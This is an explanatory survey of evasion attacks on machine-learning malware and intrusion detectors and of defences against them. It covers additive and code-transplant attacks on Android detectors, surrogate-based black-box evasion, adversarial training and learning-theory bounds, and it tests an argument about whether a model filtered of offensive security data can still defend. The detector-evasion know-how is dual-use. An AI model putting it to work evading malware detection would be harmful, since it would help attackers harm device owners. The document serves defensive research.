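# Evasion-robust malware and intrusion detection, and whether it requires the ability to generate attacks

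## Detectors, evasion and the argument in question

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices run it, for example by stealing their data or running up charges on their phone bill. A malware detector examines a program and decides whether to flag it. A network intrusion detection system does the same for network traffic. Older tools compare each sample with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have written for known attacks. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a training procedure takes a large set of samples labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and finds the characteristics that separate the two groups.

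In an *evasion attack*, an attacker changes malware or malicious traffic so that a detector classifies it as harmless even though it still does damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) classes evasion as an attack on a deployed system, in which the attacker controls only the samples that reach the detector after training. Defenders often respond by generating evasive samples and training detectors on them. But anyone who can generate such samples for a defender can also generate them for an attacker, so it matters whether robust detection requires that ability.

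### How a learned detector works

A learned detector turns a sample into *features*, a list of numbers that describe it, then combines the numbers into a score and compares the score with a threshold. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2014) describes a very simple Android detector of this kind, and researchers still test attacks against it. The detector reads an app's code and its manifest, the file in which the app declares its components and the permissions it wants. It collects eight kinds of text strings, including permissions, calls to sensitive functions and network addresses. The study's data contained about 545,000 different strings, so each app becomes a list of about 545,000 ones and zeros, with a 1 for every string that occurs in it.

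Training gives each feature a weight. The score is the weighted sum

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is 1 or 0, so in practice the detector adds up the weights of the features that the app has. It flags the app if the sum exceeds the threshold. For one malware family that secretly sends text messages to expensive premium numbers, the two heaviest features were a call that sends messages (1.12 on average) and the permission to send them (0.84). Arp and colleagues trained on two thirds of a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps and tested on the rest. The detector caught 94% of the malware and raised a false alarm on 1% of the harmless apps.

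The detector's mistakes follow from how it adds up an app's features. Most of the harmless apps it flagged used text messaging and sensitive data, and had few harmless-looking features to offset them. The one malware family it could not catch reliably mainly downloads other malicious apps, so it has too few suspicious features to reach the threshold.

Drebin performs *static* analysis, which inspects a file without running it. *Behavioural* (or dynamic) analysis runs the program and records what it does. Arp and colleagues describe run-time monitoring as very effective but too demanding to use directly on a phone, and they concede that static analysis can miss code that an app disguises or downloads later. The two methods are also vulnerable to different attacks. Adding code that never runs can change a file's static score, but it gives a behavioural detector nothing to record.

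A small invented detector makes the weakness of added-up scores easy to follow. It flags any app that scores above 0.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sends premium SMS | +2 |
| Reads contacts | +1 |
| Contains an ad library | −1 |
| Has a settings screen | −1 |
| Contains a game engine | −1.5 |

Malware that sends premium messages and reads contacts scores 3, and the detector flags it. Its author then adds an ad library, a settings screen and a game engine. The score falls to 3 − 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the app passes. It still sends the messages and reads the contacts, but the harmless features now outweigh that evidence. An attack that only adds harmless-looking content is called an *additive attack*. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *More Is Never Less* that ordinary neural networks over such feature lists share this weakness, because their first layer also sums a contribution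 from each feature.

The defender could lower the threshold to −1 and catch the altered malware. But the detector would then also flag a harmless address book that reads contacts and shows advertisements, because its score is 0.

### Counting errors and successful attacks

Flagging a harmless sample is a *false positive*, and missing a malicious one is a *false negative*. Moving the threshold trades one against the other, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, and flags 90 of the malicious apps along with 30 harmless ones. Its *recall*, the share of malware that it catches, is 90%. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two in the *F1 score*, their harmonic mean:

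F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82.

F1 describes performance on samples that nobody has altered to fool this particular detector. Attacks are usually measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of detected malicious samples that an attacker alters so that the detector misses them. If the attacker alters the 90 detected apps and the detector then misses 45 of them, the rate is 50%. The ten apps that the detector missed from the start do not count, since nobody needed to attack them. A detector can have a high F1 even when the attack success rate is very high, as the earliest studies of evasion found.

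### From spam filters to malware

Research on evading detectors began with spam filters. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two common kinds of filter on 500,000 labelled messages from Hotmail users. Both kinds add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the total with a threshold, which Lowd and Meek set so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They then studied the trick, already used by spammers, of padding a message with "good words" that are typical of legitimate email.

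Random dictionary words were useless because spammers had used them so often that they made a message look more like spam. Words that are common in ordinary English text and rare in spam worked well. An attacker with no access to the filter needed to add 112 of them to get half of the blocked spam past the first filter, and 149 for the second. An attacker who could send test messages and learn which ones were blocked needed only 29 and 9 words respectively, though finding words this effective took more than 60,000 test messages. The second filter was more accurate than the first on ordinary mail, where it missed 31% fewer spam messages.

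Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the attacks that used test messages got between 63% and nearly 100% of the previously blocked spam past the filters. Retraining on data that included attacked messages restored both filters to about their original performance. Lowd and Meek explicitly assumed that an operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

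*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended the idea to malware and generalized it. The paper describes an attacker by its goal, its knowledge of the detector and its ability to change samples. The attack computes which small change to the features would lower the score fastest, makes that change, and repeats until it reaches a limit on the total change. Biggio and colleagues tested it on detectors that count structural keywords in PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless documents. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing objects tends to corrupt the file. With the threshold set for 0.5% false positives, five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector, which sums weights as Drebin does.

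Neural networks seemed much more robust in the same test. Their score barely changes far from the boundary between harmful and harmless files, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped early. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the altered sample towards regions where harmless files are common, the search fooled the same networks far more often, which showed that their apparent robustness had come from a poor search.

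The paper sketched several defences, all of them expected to add some false positives. A designer could penalise a detector for treating unfamiliar regions as harmless, so that an attacker has to imitate legitimate files closely. The designer could also model the distribution of attacks explicitly, or add generated attacks to the training set.

### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the detector, including its features and weights. A *black-box* attacker can only submit samples and see the detector's output, which may be a score or just "harmful" or "harmless". Black-box attackers often train their own substitute detector, called a *surrogate*, and use it to plan their changes. In the PDF experiments, attackers using a surrogate trained on 100 samples were almost as successful as those with full knowledge.

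McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, measured how much a good surrogate helps an attacker. Their attacker is a program that learns by trial and error how to alter Android malware. It receives only the target's label and may query the target at most twenty times per sample. When the surrogate shared the target's design and features and differed only in its training data, the attack success rate was 96.6%. Over all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, most of them mismatched in some way, it was 78.8%. Not knowing the target lowers this attacker's success rate, but not by enough for a defender to rely on.

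An *adaptive attacker* knows or probes the defence and chooses changes to defeat it. Any claim of robustness depends on how the defence performs against this attacker. NIST warns that many machine learning defences are supported by experiments, without guarantees, so new attacks may break defences that worked against older ones.

### Feature space and problem space

The attacks described so far change numbers, but real attackers have to change programs. The *feature space* consists of the lists of numbers that a detector computes. The *problem space* consists of the real programs or traffic, which must still work after an attacker changes them. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) worked out how the two spaces relate, and later research on malware evasion has largely adopted their terms.

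A procedure φ extracts a list of features x from a program z, so that φ(z) = x. An attacker working in the feature space looks for a change δ such that the detector scores x + δ as harmless. This δ is often easy to calculate, but it is harder to find a program with the altered features, because φ generally has no inverse. Many programs can share one feature list, and some lists correspond to no program. The attacker also can't use the gradient of the score to alter the code directly, as one can with the pixels of an image, because a program does not vary smoothly. Researchers call this the *inverse mapping problem*.

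On paper, the simplest way to evade the invented detector is to set "sends premium SMS" and "reads contacts" to zero. The score drops to 0 and the app passes, but it is no longer malware. Adding features is safer but can still fail, because a real game engine comes with supporting code that has features of its own. If the engine also brought in a component with a weight of +1, the altered malware would score 0.5 instead of −0.5, and the detector would flag it. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products *side-effect features* and write them as η, so an attacker who aims for x + δ gets x + δ + η. For software, nobody can in general compute η exactly in advance.

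Here, a *working attack* is an evasive sample in the problem space that runs and keeps its malicious function. An *artificial attack* is an evasive point in the feature space, or in a model's internal representation, that need not match any real program.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that anyone who designs a problem-space attack has to specify.

- *Available transformations* are the changes that the attacker is able to make, for instance adding code but not removing it.
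- *Preserved semantics* means that the altered program still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice researchers run a set of tests or choose changes that are safe by construction.
- *Plausibility* means that the result looks like a genuine program to a person who inspects it. This is the hardest of the four to automate.
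- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives whatever the defender does before the detector computes its score, such as stripping out code that can never run.

Earlier attacks had often neglected one or more of these. One added single entries to an app's manifest, which a defender could find and delete by checking for permissions the app never uses. Another broke most of the apps it altered.

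Network attacks face similar constraints. Biggio and colleagues note that a malicious packet must contain a valid exploit, which limits how closely it can imitate ordinary traffic.

Two theorems relate the spaces. If the feature-space rules allow everything the attacker can really do, a working attack exists only if an attack in the feature space also exists. Under that condition, if no permitted change to the feature list evades the detector, no working attack does either. An attack in the feature space does not guarantee a working attack, because an evasive feature list may correspond to no program that the attacker can build. The guarantee holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change of features exactly, as someone who edits the pixels of an image can, but programs rarely allow that. Herzog and colleagues therefore treat the success of a feature-space attack as only a theoretical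 upper bound on what a real attacker could achieve.

The gap between the spaces did not protect Drebin. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted slices of code from harmless apps into malware so that the new code never runs. They assumed full knowledge of the detector and used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They split the data at random, which excludes the effect of *drift*, the change in real malware and harmless software over time that makes a detector less accurate. Every altered app their tools produced evaded the detector, but this result leaves out apps on which the transplanting software crashed. To check that an altered app still worked, they only installed and started it on an emulator. Most transplants took less than 100 seconds.

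They got the same result against a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly to force an attacker to change more features. The attacker did have to change more, but the finished apps looked much the same, in general statistics of their code and contents, as those that had evaded the ordinary version. A single transplanted slice can switch on many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort and had made the hardened detector look safer than it was.

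### Capability set and strategy

McFadden and colleagues argue that studies of evasion often confuse the *capability set*, which is the changes an attacker is able to make, with the *strategy*, which is the rule by which the attacker picks among them. A new attack may beat an old one because its strategy is better, or only because its capability set is larger.

In the scored-app example, the capability set has three additions. An attacker who may make only two of them cannot bring the score below 0.5, so no strategy succeeds. If all three are allowed, every strategy succeeds, including picking at random. Strategy starts to matter when the set is large and most of the additions in it barely change the score. If the attacker could also add any of a thousand components with weights near zero, most random picks would be wasted, but an attacker who knows the weights would still need only three.

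To separate the two, McFadden and colleagues gave every attack in their study the same capability set, several thousand code fragments from harmless apps. They also included an attacker that randomly chose what to add and when to query.

| Strategy (same capability set) | Attack success rate, all pairings |
|---|---|
| Learned policy (REPLICANT) | 78.8% |
| Greedy choice by effect on the surrogate's score | 65.2% |
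| Tree search | 61.5% |
| Random choice | 59.4% |
| Random trials, keeping those that help | 56.6% |

Choosing fragments at random achieved three quarters of the best strategy's success rate and did about as well as two published attacks. The experimental set-up narrowed the choice by excluding additions that would change nothing or conflict with the app. Even so, much of the danger in this study came from the stock of fragments rather than from skill in choosing among them.

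The averages combine very different results for individual detectors. When the surrogate matched the target, random choice got 82.6% of samples past one neural network but only 16.8% past a detector trained by reinforcement learning (by reward and penalty). The learned policy got 90.2% past the second detector. Anyone who had tested that detector only with weak strategies would have thought it robust, a mistake that the PDF experiments had also made easy years earlier.

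The percentages also depend on how the study defined malware. An app counted as malicious if at least two antivirus scanners flagged it. Raising the threshold to four scanners increased the learned policy's success rate from 78.8% to 94.1%, partly because cleaner labels produced better surrogates. The comparison between strategies is therefore more informative than any single rate.

### The argument

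The question about generating attacks becomes pointed when a language model is to supply the detection. Such a model might judge samples itself, or it might write and train a separate detector. Suppose that its developer has removed offensive security content from the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so that the model cannot help attackers. Call the result a *filtered model*. One can argue that it will be a poor defender as well:

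1. To withstand an adaptive attacker, a detector must fit what that attacker can do.
2. Fitting it requires examples of attacks that evade it.
3. These examples must be working attacks.
4. Making working attacks takes offensive knowledge that filtering removes.
5. The model that supplies the detection must make the attacks itself.

Therefore a filtered model cannot supply evasion-robust detection.

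If any of the five premises is false, this argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

Premise 1 concerns the capability set. Weights that suit a defender who expects attackers only to add components may fail if attackers can rewrite the malicious code. McFadden and colleagues found that detectors hardened against one set of changes lost much of their robustness as the attacker became able to make others. The argument does not need the stronger reading of the premise, in which the detector must also fit the attacker's strategy.

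According to premise 2, a defender who knows what attackers can do still needs samples of them doing it to make a detector robust. This rules out alternatives such as building the attacker's limits directly into the form of the detector. The premise is appealing because learned detectors get their weights from examples. When Arp and colleagues left a malware family out of the training data, Drebin had difficulty detecting it; adding ten samples of the family raised the average detection rate by more than 25 percent. *Adversarial training* applies the same idea to evasion by training a detector on attacks generated against it, usually over several rounds.

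Premise 3 rules out artificial attacks as a substitute. The worry is that a detector trained on impossible feature lists may give up accuracy to guard against programs that nobody can build. It may also miss the side effects of real changes.

Premise 4 makes a claim about what the work requires and another about what filtering removes, and it fails if either is wrong. It also depends on what counts as offensive knowledge. For example, the transplant attack on Drebin used methods for analysing and moving code that ordinary software engineers also use, and combined them with knowledge of the detector to evade it.

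An *attack oracle* is anything that takes a detector and a sample and returns a version of the sample that evades the detector, if it can find one. It could be a language model, a search program or a team of human testers. Premise 5 requires the filtered model to be its own oracle. This rules out having the model build the detector while a separate oracle attacks it and returns the samples that got through.

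## What learning theory says about modelling the attacker

Ordinary learning theory assumes that a detector's training samples and the samples it sees in use come from the same source. An attacker who reacts to the detector breaks this assumption, so a theory of evasion has to describe the attacker too. Early work specified what attackers want and what they give up by making each change. Later work gave the learner access to attacks but no description of the attacker's capabilities. This makes it possible to test premise 1, that a detector must fit the attacker's capabilities, and to ask how much access to attacks a learner needs.

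### Detection as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer earns a fixed reward for each spam message that gets through and takes a penalty for each change to a message. The spammer looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that get a message past the filter, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the reward. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words. Each added word carries a penalty of 1 and a delivered message earns 20, so the spammer will add at most about 20 words.

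The filter estimates how probable a given message is among spam and among legitimate mail. To prepare it for the attack, Dalvi and colleagues replaced the first of these probabilities with the probability of seeing the message after the spammer has made changes:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would send as x′.

The adjusted filter can classify a harmless-looking message as spam if many spam messages would end up looking like it. The adjustment is calculated from the spammer's costs and the original training data, so it doesn't require collecting attacked messages. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. The adjusted filter missed 93 of the attacked messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

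The result depends on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows the filter's probabilities but believes that the filter has not adapted. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how attackers can learn enough about a filter to evade it. The formula also prepares the filter for only one spammer strategy. If that strategy calls for disguising a certain message, the formula gives the message zero probability of arriving undisguised, so a spammer can get it past the filter by leaving it undisguised.

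Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simple form of the game, in which each change either costs 1 or is impossible, always has an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Calculating it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which nobody has. When they let the two sides keep adapting to each other, their strategies never stabilized. The spammer's "good words" appeared in so much spam that the filter stopped treating them as harmless. The spammer then dropped them, and they became good words again.

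A *leader-follower game* (or Stackelberg game) gives the attacker the last move. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes a version in which the defender fixes the detector's weights w, and the attacker sees them and alters samples to minimise its own loss. The defender therefore seeks the weights that do best after the attacker's response. These are generally hard to compute, because evaluating any choice of weights requires solving the attacker's problem first.

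Brückner and Scheffer proved that the two problems reduce to a single problem if the attacker's loss is smooth and convex, the cost of a change grows with the square of its size in the feature space, and every point in that space corresponds to a real sample. The attacker's best response is then to move each sample along the weight vector w, from φ(x) to φ(x) + τw, where τ depends on the attacker's costs. The last condition fails for programs because of the inverse mapping problem, so a malware detector trained against this response is prepared for feature vectors that may not correspond to any real program.

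The attacker in this model pursues its own interests, which need not be the exact opposite of the defender's. A spammer, for example, wants to sell something and gains nothing from filter errors that don't help it do so. Brückner and Scheffer compared filters on four collections of real email, training on older messages and testing on later ones. Their best leader-follower filter did significantly better than a worst-case version in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. It beat an ordinary filter by 69 to 6 on the same measure, but had little advantage (16 to 14) over a filter designed for a game in which both sides move at once. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) analyses games of that kind. These tests measured how well the filters coped with changes in ordinary email over time, with no attacker responding to these particular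 filters.

### Retraining against an attack oracle

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, dropped the need for a particular model of the attacker. Their method works with any attack oracle and any training procedure:

1. Train a detector.
2. Have the oracle attack it with every malicious sample in the original training set.
3. Add the evasive versions to the training data, keep all the earlier ones, and train again.
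4. Stop when the oracle returns nothing new.

If the number of possible feature lists is finite, the process always stops. In the experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

The guarantee follows from the stopping rule. At the end, whatever the oracle would do to the final detector is already in the training data. The detector's training loss, a number that measures its errors, therefore includes its errors on those attacks:

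lowest achievable loss under attack ≤ final detector's loss under attack ≤ final detector's training loss.

A low training loss thus means that the oracle can do little damage, at least with the malware in the training set. Li and colleagues warn that removing or reweighting the old attacks in the data loses this guarantee. The guarantee also fails if real attackers find better evasions than the oracle does, which is a serious risk because finding the best evasion is computationally intractable for many models of attack. For an oracle that searches from several random starting points, they proved a weaker bound with an added term for the chance that the search misses the best attack.

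The oracle can also be built from records of human attacks. Li and colleagues built one from an earlier experiment in which volunteers tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. Retraining against this model made a filter considerably more robust to the volunteers' actual messages. The volunteers were much weaker attackers than the automated search, so a defender who relied on them alone would be preparing only for weaker attacks.

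### Learning when the possible changes are unknown

The retraining bound covers only the malware in the training set. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro asked when a learner can also withstand attacks that start from new samples, without being told the capability set. In their model, the attacker can turn each sample x into anything in an unknown set U(x), and a detector is robust on x if it classifies every member of U(x) correctly. The learner has a class of candidate detectors, such as all linear detectors over a given list of features, and most of the results assume that at least one of them is fully robust.

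Two measures of the class determine how hard the task is. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of samples that the candidates can label in every possible way. For example, detectors that compute the same risk score and flag every program above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. The cut-off can be set to flag or pass any single program, but no cut-off flags the lower-scoring of two programs and passes the higher-scoring one. A small VC dimension means a learner needs few samples when nobody is attacking.

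The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner. The opponent picks samples one at a time, sees the learner's answer to each and then announces the true label. At least one candidate must fit all the labels announced so far. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, the opponent can repeatedly choose a program in the middle of the remaining range and declare the learner's answer wrong. Each mistake halves the range, so the opponent can force ten and the Littlestone dimension is 10. On a continuous scale the opponent can force mistakes forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

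Suppose a security company has 1,024 candidate detectors and knows that at least one is fully robust, but not which. It classifies each program by majority vote. An attacker who sees how the vote works alters a piece of malware so that 700 candidates, and therefore the majority vote, classify it as harmless. Once the company learns that the program was malicious, it discards those 700 candidates and keeps the other 324.

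Every successful attack needs at least half of the remaining candidates to be wrong, so each one removes at least half:

1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

The robust candidate is never wrong, so it always stays. If ten attacks succeed, no other candidate remains and the attacker cannot succeed again. This limit of ten does not depend on how many changes the attacker can make or how cleverly it chooses among them. The company has never invented an attack or even listed the possible changes.

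By the same argument, at most log₂ N attacks can succeed when there are N candidates. Montasser and colleagues proved more generally that, against the best learner, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is never more than log₂ N and can be much smaller.

A neural network with a million weights of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so counting candidates gives a limit of 32 million successful attacks, and no computer could take a vote among that many candidates. The limit would also hold only if one of those settings were fully robust and the company discovered each successful attack before the next one. If nobody reports an evasive file for a month, the attacker can use it thousands of times.

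**A perfect oracle.** Most vendors would rather harden a detector before release than learn from successful attacks on customers. A perfect oracle finds an evasive version of a sample whenever one exists and otherwise confirms that there is none. The learner checks its training samples with the oracle, corrects the detector after each successful attack, and starts again until a full pass produces no successful attacks. In the company's case it makes at most ten corrections. The finished detector depends only on the few samples that led to corrections but is robust on all the others, which is good evidence that it will be robust on new samples.

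**An imperfect oracle.** Real attack programs sometimes fail to find an evasion that exists. Montasser and colleagues' method for this case corrects the detector each time the attack program, or oracle, beats it, and releases the first version that survives a long enough run of attacks on fresh samples. With at most ten corrections, there are at most eleven versions to test. A version that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 0.5% chance of surviving 540 attacks. Testing all eleven this way takes fewer than 6,000 samples, which is enough to be 95% confident that the released detector fails at most 1% of the time against this oracle.

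The table gives the general bounds without constant factors. Here d is the Littlestone dimension, ε is the error rate the defender will accept, and δ is the accepted chance that the procedure fails.

| Access to attacks | Samples needed | Attacks or oracle calls | Protection against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live attacker | None in advance | At most d successful attacks | Any attacker, while updates continue |
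| Perfect oracle | (d + log(1/δ)) / ε | d × number of samples | Every change in the unknown set |
| Imperfect oracle | d log(d/δ) / ε | Same as samples | The same oracle, if it does not adapt |

With a perfect oracle, a more elaborate method can make the number of samples depend on the VC dimension and a related measure instead of d, but the number of oracle calls then grows exponentially with those measures. If no candidate is fully robust, a simple method keeps the error rate to about twice the best candidate's. Montasser and colleagues left that case open for live attackers and imperfect oracles.

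They also proved that a learner must encounter some attacks if it doesn't know the set of changes. With the 1,024 cut-offs, for any learner, there is a set of changes and an attacker that will succeed about five times, even if the learner knows exactly how unaltered samples are distributed. The proof constructs many possible sets of changes that call for different cut-offs. Unaltered samples look the same whichever set is the real one, so the learner can identify it only from attacks.

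### Efficient attackers and tamper detection

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) links how easy it is to attack with how easy it is to learn a defence. The attacker sees only the detector's answers to its queries, and every query must be a permitted change to a sample. The attacker is *perfect* if it finds an evasion for every sample that has one, and *efficient* if the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of samples.

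Suppose a detector adds up two weighted features and an attacker can change the features by a total of at most 1. The permitted changes form a diamond around each sample. If any point in the diamond is classified differently from the sample, at least one of the four corners is too. Four extra queries are therefore enough to tell whether any permitted change alters the detector's answer. If the permitted changes form a circle instead, no fixed number of queries is always enough.

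When such an attacker exists, the learner can add its queries to the training data to represent the whole set of possible changes. A detector that classifies all of them correctly is robust on the original samples. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that robust learning then needs roughly as few samples as ordinary learning, if some candidate detector is fully robust and the class meets a technical condition. Their theorem shows that efficient attacks are sufficient for efficient robust learning. The argument about filtered models depends on such attacks being necessary, which the theorem does not support.

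A defender who tries to detect tampered inputs instead of classifying them correctly faces a problem that is nearly as hard, as Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a model can reject inputs as tampered with and withstands changes up to a distance ε, meaning that it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version. One can turn this model into a classifier that never rejects an input and withstands changes up to ε/2.

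If the model accepts the input, the new classifier uses the model's answer. If the model rejects it, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the model accepts, and uses the model's label for that input. The search always finds one, because the original input is within range. The label is right because everything within range is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The search is usually far too slow to run, but the construction needs no extra training data.

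Tramèr used this to check 14 published defences for image classifiers. In 12 cases the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For example, one defence had a reported accuracy of 75% against changes up to a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the defences had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

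The theorem does not carry over directly to malware. It assumes a true distance, which is the same in both directions, whereas an attacker may be able to add code to a program but not remove any. It also assumes the attacker can alter inputs of every class, while malware authors alter only malware. Still, it is a reason to be suspicious of reports that a simple check for tampering works much better than the best robust detectors.

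### What a learner has to receive

Premise 1 holds in its weaker reading. Without information about the capability set (the changes an attacker can make), even unlimited clean data cannot make a detector robust in general. The detector doesn't have to fit the attacker's strategy, because if it classifies correctly under every possible change, it doesn't matter which one the attacker chooses. Dalvi and colleagues' filter illustrates the risk of fitting the strategy too closely.

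A learner can get the information as a description instead of as examples. In earlier work, Montasser and colleagues showed that a learner that knows the set of changes can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension. If the learner has only a perfect oracle, the class must also have a finite Littlestone dimension. Cut-offs on a continuous scale have a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so for them, knowing what the attacker can do helps more than any fixed number of attacks. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim.

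But the learner must be able to use the description to find a detector that correctly classifies every permitted version of every training sample. This is manageable if a few extreme versions can stand in for the whole set, or if the detector's form rules out a class of evasions. For real programs the set is usually vast and irregular, and searching it for versions that the detector misses is what an attack oracle does.

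These theorems do not support premise 5. The oracle is always separate from the learner, which hands over a detector and receives attacks without having to know how they were made. Somebody still has to provide the oracle, and for software a perfect one is impossible. It would have to confirm that no working attack exists, but no general procedure can decide even whether an altered program still behaves like the original. In practice, a defender who trains against an oracle gets at best the guarantee for an imperfect one, and an attacker with better tools than the oracle may still evade the detector.

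## Adversarial training on generated attacks

For real programs, a defender needs a practical way to find the versions of each sample that the detector misclassifies. Adversarial training uses an attack to find them. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) call it the only defence that can make a detector robust in practice. Premise 2 is false as a general claim, but the experimental results of adversarial training are the strongest evidence that it holds in practice.

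### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make a detector's average loss on its training samples as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each sample with the largest loss that an attacker could cause by altering that sample:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a sample, y is its true label and f_θ is the detector with weights θ. The set Δ(x) contains every version of x that the attacker can make, so it expresses the capability set. The loss L is large when the detector is confidently wrong.

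The inner maximum in the formula is the attack, which searches for the version of each sample that gives the current detector the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that the detector classifies even these versions correctly. New weights change which version gives the highest loss, so the defender has to alternate between the two steps.

With a small capability set, the defender could find the maximum by trying every version of an app. Against the invented detector from the first section, an attacker with three possible additions can make 2³ = 8 versions. The stock of McFadden and colleagues has 3,143 code fragments that affect Drebin's features. If all of them could be combined freely, each app would have 2^3,143 versions, a number with 947 digits. An attack oracle therefore has to search for damaging versions and may miss the worst one, so its result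 is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

One round of training on the invented detector goes as follows.

1. *Attack.* The oracle finds the evasion from the first section: adding an ad library, a settings screen and a game engine lowers the malware's score from 3 to −0.5.
2. *Collect.* The defender adds this version to the training data with the label "malicious".
3. *Retrain.* The detector now has to give the altered app a score above 0. It can do so by raising the weight of "sends premium SMS" from 2 to 3, which gives 3 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5.
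4. *Repeat.* The oracle attacks the new detector and finds nothing, because it has no more additions to make.

The new weight makes the detector flag some harmless apps. An app that collects donations by premium SMS and has an ad library and a settings screen used to score 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and pass, but it now scores 1. The protection also covers only the additions available to the oracle. If an attacker finds a fourth harmless component with a weight of −1, such as a map viewer, the malware scores −0.5 and passes again. Both problems appear in experiments on real detectors.

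### Fifteen rounds against a learned attacker

McFadden and colleagues ran this loop on seven Android detectors. They used a version of their neural network attacker, REPLICANT, with full access to the detector's score and no limit on queries. The attacker starts with no information about which fragments are useful. At each step it receives the app's current feature list and picks a fragment to add, and its reward is proportional to the resulting drop in the malware score. Over many attempts it learns which fragments to add to which kinds of app.

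All seven detectors used Drebin's features. The original Drebin design and the hardened version, which spreads its weights more evenly, were linear. Another was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other four were neural networks. The procedure extends a 15-round method from earlier work. In each round, McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker against the current detector, added every distinct evasive sample it found to the training data, and retrained the detector. They then tested the result on malware from the following two years.

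The number of new attacks fell from about 16,000 in the first round to about 1,700 in the fifth. When the attacker got the same amount of training in every round, the number dropped to 134 by the tenth round and 82 by the last. When McFadden and colleagues doubled the attacker's training every five rounds, it found 3,444 new attacks in round eleven. A shortage of new attacks may therefore just mean that the attacker needs more training. This is a problem for any defender who follows Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's rule of stopping when the oracle returns nothing new.

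For comparison, McFadden and colleagues hardened the same detectors with APG, a greedy attack developed from the code transplants of Pierazzi and colleagues. APG had the same fragments and the same full access. The table shows the average attack success rate after 15 rounds.

| Detectors trained on attacks by | Attacked by REPLICANT | Attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

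Training on REPLICANT's attacks protected the detectors against both attackers, including one whose attacks were not in the training data. Training on APG's attacks gave much less protection, even against APG.

The results behind these averages varied widely between detectors. Training on APG's attacks did not help the original linear detector, which both attackers still evaded at least 99.9% of the time. The random forest appeared to benefit greatly, with APG evading it only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT still evaded it 77.4% of the time. Training on REPLICANT's attacks was not always more effective, since APG evaded one neural network about half the time whichever attacker had supplied the network's training samples.

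### What makes an attack useful for training

McFadden and colleagues attribute REPLICANT's advantage to the diversity of its attacks. APG is deterministic and always takes the fragment that seems to help most, so in each round it uses only a small share of the available fragments. The detector learns to resist those few combinations, but another attacker can evade it with others. REPLICANT chooses partly at random while it is learning, and the defender collects evasive samples throughout that process, so the detector is trained on many variants of each piece of malware.

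The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. REPLICANT is also the stronger attacker, and its training budget grew from one stage to the next. Some of its advantage may come from finding more damaging attacks, or from finding more of them.

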